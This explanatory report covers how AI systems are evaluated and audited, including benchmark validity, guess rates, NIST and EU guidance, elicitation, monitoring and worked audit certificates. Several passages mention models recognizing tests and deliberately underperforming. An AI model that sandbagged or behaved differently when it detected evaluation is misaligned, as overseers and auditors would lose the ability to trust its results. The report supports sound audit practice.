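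A drop in visible signs of test awareness is hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, found that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of the tests, or its awareness might be less visible.

A model may recognize a test without behaving differently in it. Recognition probably makes little difference on a task such as decoding a rot-2 message, because a model that lacks the skill cannot acquire it by noticing the test. It matters more for claims about conduct, such as whether an agent follows restrictions or reports its mistakes. It also matters for claims that a model cannot do something, because the model could deliberately do badly.

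One remedy is to build tests from real work, which gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behavior based on a simulated deployment with the company's internal Codex traffic. In an update to the card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider signs that the model recognized it was being tested.

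### Does a model signal that it has left its envelope?

A model's narrow range of abilities would be less of a problem if the model declined to answer whenever it was likely to be wrong. The AA-Omniscience test, from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, uses factual questions on many topics to measure how often a model guesses instead of declining when it does not answer correctly. These are results from autumn 2026.

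| Model | Reasoning effort | Share of such questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

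Users would notice the difference. Suppose two models each know the answers to half of the questions. If one guesses on 4% of the rest and declines the others, about 96% of the answers it gives are correct. If the other guesses on 59%, only about 63% are. A user can mostly trust the first model's answers but has to check all of the second's.

Knowing more does not make a model better at declining to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test and the highest guess rate in the table. Google's newer Carbon ranked higher overall than Argon but guessed nearly three times as often. An overall ranking can hide such a change. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in its main index and avoiding wrong guesses 5%. A rise in the guess rate from 4% to 59% would therefore lower a model's score by less than three points out of 100.

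A model's stated confidence may not help either. On factual questions, Apple's on-device model reported an average confidence of about 99% and was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Pandey and colleagues also looked for clues that a user could see, such as an answer's length or hedging words. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a classifier using 15 such features picked the correct one about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

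Asking the model the same question five times, and withholding the result if the answers disagreed too much, worked much better. On a set of false-premise questions, this cut confidently invented answers from 75% to under 3%. On ordinary factual questions, it raised the accuracy of the answers given from 43% to 83%, but the system answered only 28% of the questions. The method also takes five times as much computation, and it cannot catch an error that the model makes every time, such as always turning "owl" into "own".

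Some systems instead look for unusual inputs. This would not have helped in Mansouri and Arai's simulation, where measures of unusualness were almost unrelated to the gap between benchmark and deployment. The candidates were ordinary, but the benchmark had not measured what mattered in deployment. AA-Omniscience covers only factual questions, so a low guess rate on it does not show that an agent would stop when it could not do a programming task.

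### When benchmark scores did predict performance in use

Benchmarks can help predict how models will do in use, especially which of two models people will prefer. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a method that reweights benchmark questions until the total scores rank a set of models in the same order as an outside measure of preference. The reweighted benchmark can then be used to rank new models, which worked surprisingly well in experiments with 4,576 models and six benchmarks. Existing questions therefore contain information about preferences that a simple average can obscure.

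The preferences in these experiments came from seven reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answers people will like. So the benchmarks predicted a substitute for people's judgments, not results at work. The method also predicts a ranking, which could help a buyer choose between two models, but an auditor could not learn from it how often the chosen one fails.

Early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra only partly matched its benchmark results. It ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index, and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. Most of the feedback was negative. People who post their opinions are not a random sample of users, so these reactions do not show how often the model fails.

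More specific tests had already found related weaknesses. OpenAI's tests had revealed the unmentioned obstacles, and Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about code because it omitted key facts more often. A buyer who needed complete reports would have learned more from these results than from the overall ranking.

The most direct evidence would compare a system's benchmark score with its error rate on real work. This is difficult because the correct answers may arrive late or never, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out. A law firm could make the comparison by grading a sample of its own memos, but it would have to grade more as its requests and software changed. Such changes are one reason the paper argues for auditing systems throughout their use.

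## What audit standards ask for and what auditors can sign

Official guidance on AI evaluation mostly covers how to run a test and report the results. Auditors have to judge for themselves what a result implies about cases nobody tested. The guidance is also new, and two of the main documents are drafts.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks for language models | Voluntary; draft of January 2026, comments closed in March |
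| NIST AI 200-2 | Building an evaluation for a particular organization | Draft of August 2026, comments closed in October |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Evaluating the most advanced models for large-scale risks | Voluntary; final version published in July 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems in use | Published in March 2026; a survey of open problems, not a standard |

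### The two NIST drafts

In an automated benchmark, a program gives a model a set of tasks and marks the answers. AI 800-2 collects practices for running such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls these practices preliminary and says automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

According to a comment by researchers at Princeton University, the draft says evaluators should define their objective, choose benchmarks that serve it, test under conditions close to actual use, and qualify the claims they make from the results. The draft identifies two sources of random variation: the model's inconsistency between runs and the choice of test items. It also warns that the statistical analysis may leave out other factors, such as the format of the prompt. An auditor therefore can't assume that a reported margin of error covers a change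 in wording, let alone a new variant of the task.

The Princeton researchers also want claims about an agent to state its intended use, because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if it acts alone. They point to aviation, where a system has to meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be.

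*Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published it in July 2026. The guide recommends, for example, checking automated marking against human judgments on a representative sample. However, it does not cover how to interpret results, which is the part an auditor has to sign.

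AI 200-2 starts from the organization that will use the system. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) presents a four-stage method for building a custom assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the stages, which a law firm might apply as follows.

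1. *Articulate and organize.* The firm decides that it most needs to know how often the system misses a decisive precedent.
2. *Define and construct.* It collects past requests for which its lawyers know the precedents.
3. *Apply and measure.* It runs the complete system on these requests and counts the omissions.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* It decides what the count justifies, and what the test left out.

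This order would have prevented the mistake in Reynolds's legal example, where neither study counted missed precedents. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, says the draft also warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. But custom evaluations from two firms may not give comparable results, and a firm that designs its own test can make it easy.

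NIST is still adding to this guidance. On November 24 it sought comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with an AI system's help.

### Validity in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Code of Practice is one way to meet them. The Commission's power to enforce these duties was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover about five to 15 companies. It concerns risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, so most of the evaluations it requires test whether a model can do something dangerous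 rather than whether it does a customer's work well.

Under the chapter, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, evaluations need three qualities.

- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test setting. Companies can show it with large samples, by keeping test data out of training, and by repeating the test with different prompts and conditions.
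- **External validity** means that the result can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Companies can show it by documenting the test environment, how that differs from the real world, and how varied it is.
- **Reproducibility** means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

External validity is the closest of these to the auditor's problem, but the suggested evidence for it is weak. A company could accurately document that all its test messages were in rot-13 and that users will send messages in other shifts. An auditor would then know how the test differed from use and what to test next, but not whether the model could decode rot-2.

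In one case, the Code treats benchmark scores almost as a certificate. A company can classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model if its scores on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities are no more than negligibly higher. The company then doesn't need independent external evaluators for that model. But equal scores can hide a new ability. If the benchmark contained only rot-13 problems, a model that had newly learned rot-2 would score the same as its predecessor.

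Two further conditions in the Code reduce this risk. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. It must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty. These safeguards depend on what the company knows and can reasonably foresee, so they protect least against an ability that nobody thought to look for.

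### Why an inability claim is hard to sign

A single success disproves the claim that a model can't do a task, but a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance by rewriting prompts, adding tools, allowing more computation and sometimes training it further. The Code requires developers to use at least the elicitation methods available to likely misusers, and to give the model the tools and scaffolding it will have when deployed.

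Even with a perfect prompt, the number of attempts matters. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 0.3% of independent attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, and can recognize a success, has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

Models can also fail tests on purpose. The Code's definition of deception covers cases where a model detects an evaluation and underperforms. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. More generally, it warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will perform in practice.

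An auditor can rarely sign "the model cannot do this". The evidence usually supports a statement about the search instead, such as "a team with these skills, tools and budget did not find a way to make the model do this in 20 business days". The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. The reader then has to judge whether an attacker could do better than that team.

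Elicitation can also make a competence claim too strong. Repeatedly adjusting a prompt to the test items can inflate the score, as with any reused test set. If customers will write their own requests, a result obtained with an expert's prompt does not describe the service they will receive unless the product has that prompt built in.

### Five ways an audit can produce its own result

An auditor who has chosen the right claim still depends on software to test it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined how this software can go wrong without the reported figures showing it. They audited five safety benchmarks, using 200 items from each, with two open seven-billion-parameter models, for a total of ten model-benchmark combinations.

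Their method was to edit the test questions and see whether the scores changed when they should. Some edits altered only the format or wording and should make little difference, while others altered the feature that the benchmark was meant to measure. The researchers compared the effects with the ratio

CSR = |Δ_attribute| / max(|Δ_format|, |Δ_wording|, 0.01),

where each Δ is the average size of the change in score. A high ratio suggests that the scores respond more to the feature of interest than to superficial changes. Li and colleagues found five kinds of failure in their own work.

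| Failure | Example from the case study |
|---|---|
| An edit never reaches the model | On two benchmarks, an edit to the answer labels never appeared in the prompts that the scoring program used |
| The program misreads answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA and marked the other 56% wrong |
| The scoring does not match the benchmark | On CrowS-Pairs, a score of 99% looked like excellent fairness but meant an almost total preference for stereotypes |
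| The margin of error ignores pairing | The software resampled original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belonged with its original |
| The ratio has two possible meanings | On BBQ, a score that did not change when the questions named different social groups could mean a fair model or a broken benchmark |

The researchers introduced one of the scoring errors while fixing another fault. The new program looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither was there, so the program used a default answer. As a result, edits to format and wording had zero effect, while the other edits had an apparent effect of 0.2. The formula would give a ratio of 0.2/0.01 = 20, which looks like a strong result but reflects only the default. The researchers noticed the error when they inspected individual outputs.

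The same thing could easily happen in a cipher audit. Suppose a bug causes the program that should vary the shift to write every prompt in rot-13, while still labeling the results rot-1 to rot-25. A model that can decode only rot-13 would appear to pass on all 25 shifts. Reading a few of the prompts would reveal the mistake, but enlarging the sample would not.

Li and colleagues propose six checks that a result should pass before anyone treats it as confirmatory evidence. None of their ten results qualified. Three came from benchmarks that the method did not suit, three relied on unvalidated scoring, and two failed a numerical check. The other two, both on TruthfulQA, passed every check that the researchers had implemented but remained "exploratory" because two of the six checks were still only proposals. Since no result could have qualified, the fact that none did is not evidence that the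 benchmarks are invalid. One case study also cannot show how common such failures are in other audits.

It does show that broken software can produce plausible figures. The researchers ask auditors to publish a history of the errors they found, including how each one looked in the results, how they discovered it, and how much the figures changed after they fixed it. A certificate could include this history as an annex.

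### Certifying a limited domain and watching its edges

An auditor can certify a system for a limited domain and require the operator to watch for departures from it. Automated driving already uses such a domain, called the operational design domain. A cipher service could declare that it accepts English messages of up to 200 letters, with a stated shift from 1 to 25. The auditor would test within these limits, and the service would refuse everything else.

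Software can enforce some limits exactly, such as by rejecting a message of 201 letters or a shift of 26. It can distinguish encoded messages in ordinary English from encoded passwords less precisely, and GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly between the two.

The "competence envelope" proposal of August 2026 adds a requirement about explanations. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, the envelope is the set of operating conditions ω for which

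*C*(ω) ≥ 1 − α and *F*(ω) ≥ 1 − β.

*C* measures how reliable the predictions are, *F* measures how faithfully the explanations reflect the way the model works, and α and β are the permitted shortfalls. The conditions vary in four ways: change in the data, scarcity of data, tampering, and limited computing resources. As conditions worsen in any of these ways, the envelope ends where either guarantee first fails.

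The case for the second guarantee depends on a theorem about models that look the same in a test, like the flawless and faulty models in Wu and colleagues' proof. For example, one cipher model might work properly, while another is identical except that it outputs nonsense whenever a message contains the word "zebra". If that word cannot occur in the test messages, no method that uses only the test outputs can tell the two models apart better than chance.

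The paper concludes that detecting such a fault before deployment requires access to the model's internals, for example to measure how sensitive its answers are to each input feature. This conclusion depends on a fixed test distribution. An auditor who thought to try messages containing "zebra" would find the fault without looking inside. The theorem also doesn't show that real models often contain such faults. In practice, *F* compares the model with a reference profile, so somebody first has to establish that the reference is sound.

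The proposal includes a monitor that estimates from the inputs alone whether a system has left its envelope. On a collection of texts about climate, the monitor's readings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the system's errors up to six years ahead. Withholding answers when the monitor gave a warning cut the error by 28%, but most of the error remained. Such a monitor can miss failures on inputs that look ordinary, as in Mansouri and Arai's simulation.

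Monitoring in general has no settled methods yet. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They give three reasons to measure systems in use: to confirm that they work as expected, to track unforeseen outputs and gradual changes, and to find unexpected consequences in new settings. They sort monitoring into six kinds.

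- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: does the service run consistently?
- Human factors: is the system clear to the people who use it, and of high quality?
- Security: can it withstand attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it benefit people more widely?

The certificate for a cipher service depends mainly on the first kind of monitoring, but a company that checked only whether its servers were running could also claim to monitor the service. Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to measure or how to divide the work between people and software.

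For ciphers, the operator could check 200 fresh messages a week, eight for each shift, and suspend the service if six or more fail. If the true error rate is 1% on every shift, this rule will cause a false alarm about one week in 60. If the rate rises to 5%, the check will detect the rise in the first week about 94% of the time. If an update leaves the model unable to decode one shift, all eight messages for that shift will fail and set off the alarm. A sample drawn in proportion to use could easily miss this failure, because it might contain no messages in a rare shift.

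A general-purpose model has no fixed boundary. People can ask it for a poem, a tax calculation or a diagnosis, and no auditor can list every possible request. This is a good reason not to certify the model itself. But a company that deploys the model can limit its own product by restricting who uses it, what inputs it accepts, which tools it has and what happens to the output. The law firm could limit its system to memos on employment law in one country, with a lawyer reading every draft.

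This reply works only if something enforces the boundary. An instruction to users not to ask about tax law only declares a boundary, and the system will still answer if they ask. A filter that sorts requests will make mistakes, so the auditor has to test the filter too. The limits also make the product less useful, and a company may widen them after the audit. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) recommends ongoing evaluation over one-off technical tests. Under such a system, the company would need new evidence each time it widened the limits.

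### What access auditors have

Only the developer can provide some of the evidence an auditor needs. Outsiders usually cannot find out how often the developer consulted a test set, how many cipher shifts the training data contained, or whether the model has changed since the audit. Under the Code, evaluation teams should receive adequate access, including where appropriate to the model's internal activations, its chains of thought, relevant training data and a version with the fewest safeguards. The word "appropriate" leaves room for disagreement about how much access evaluation teams should get.

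By late 2026 a few evaluators had much closer access than usual. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

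OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements could help with the hardest parts of an audit, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, but they depend on agreements with the companies being examined. An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI also cannot certify every product that other companies build on the models. The auditor of a cipher service would more often have an ordinary customer account, the operator's records and whatever the developer has published.

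### Two certificates for a cipher service

Suppose an auditor with this ordinary access examines a service that decodes messages for one customer, and the service worked well on every shift except rot-2. The evidence would support the following certificate.

> We tested version 4.2 of the decoding service, with the model, instructions and software listed in the annex. After this version was final, we drew 619 sentences at random for each of the 25 shifts from the customer's 2026 message archive, encoded them and submitted them through the ordinary customer interface. The service decoded all 619 correctly for every shift except shift 2, where 40 failed. We certify, with 95% confidence for all 24 other shifts together, that the error rate on sentences from this archive is at most 1% for each. We do not certify shift 2 or any other kind of message. This certificate lapses if anyone changes a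 component in the annex, or if six or more messages in total fail in a weekly check of eight fresh messages from each certified shift.

Each part of the wording limits the claim to what the auditor has evidence for.

| Wording | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "version 4.2 ... listed in the annex" | A different model, prompt or tool could change the results |
| "After this version was final" | The developers could not have tuned the service to these sentences |
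| "at random ... from the customer's 2026 message archive" | Random sampling supports a claim about the rest of the archive, and only the archive |
| "through the ordinary customer interface" | The test uses the same system as the customer and gives the model fewer signs of a test |
| "95% confidence in the whole list" | With 619 sentences per shift, the total risk of wrongly listing any shift is at most 5% |
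| "at most 1% for each" | An average over the shifts could hide a bad one |
| "We do not certify shift 2 ... or any other kind of message" | Shift 2 failed, and the test contained no passwords, product codes or other languages |
| "This certificate lapses if ..." | The sample cannot show that future messages will resemble the archive, or that the service will stay the same |

The auditor tested every shift on the list, so the only untested cases this certificate covers are new sentences. The certificate also allows for occasional errors, so a customer who could not tolerate any would also need a program that checks each answer.

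Another auditor might have only the score from the mixed test described at the beginning, in which 60 of every 61 messages were in rot-13, and sign this certificate instead.

> The model scored 98% on a held-out test of shift ciphers. It has therefore learned to decode shift ciphers, including shifts not in the test. It will decode any message correctly in any product that uses it. It cannot break the Vigenère cipher.

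The first sentence is true, but it omits the mix of shifts. The word "therefore" in the second sentence marks an inference from tested to untested shifts. The auditor has no evidence for that inference, and GPT-4 was a counterexample to it.

"Any message" turns an average into a claim about every case, which a random sample cannot support even for rot-13. The claim also contradicts the score, because the model failed on 2% of the test. "Any product" extends the claim to prompts, tools and software that nobody tested. Because the claim has no version number or expiry date, it would also apply to every later version of the model.

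The last sentence is a claim that the model can't do something, and a test of shift ciphers is no evidence for it. Even if the auditor had tried some Vigenère messages and the model had failed, the certificate should report only what the auditor tried: the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the time allowed.
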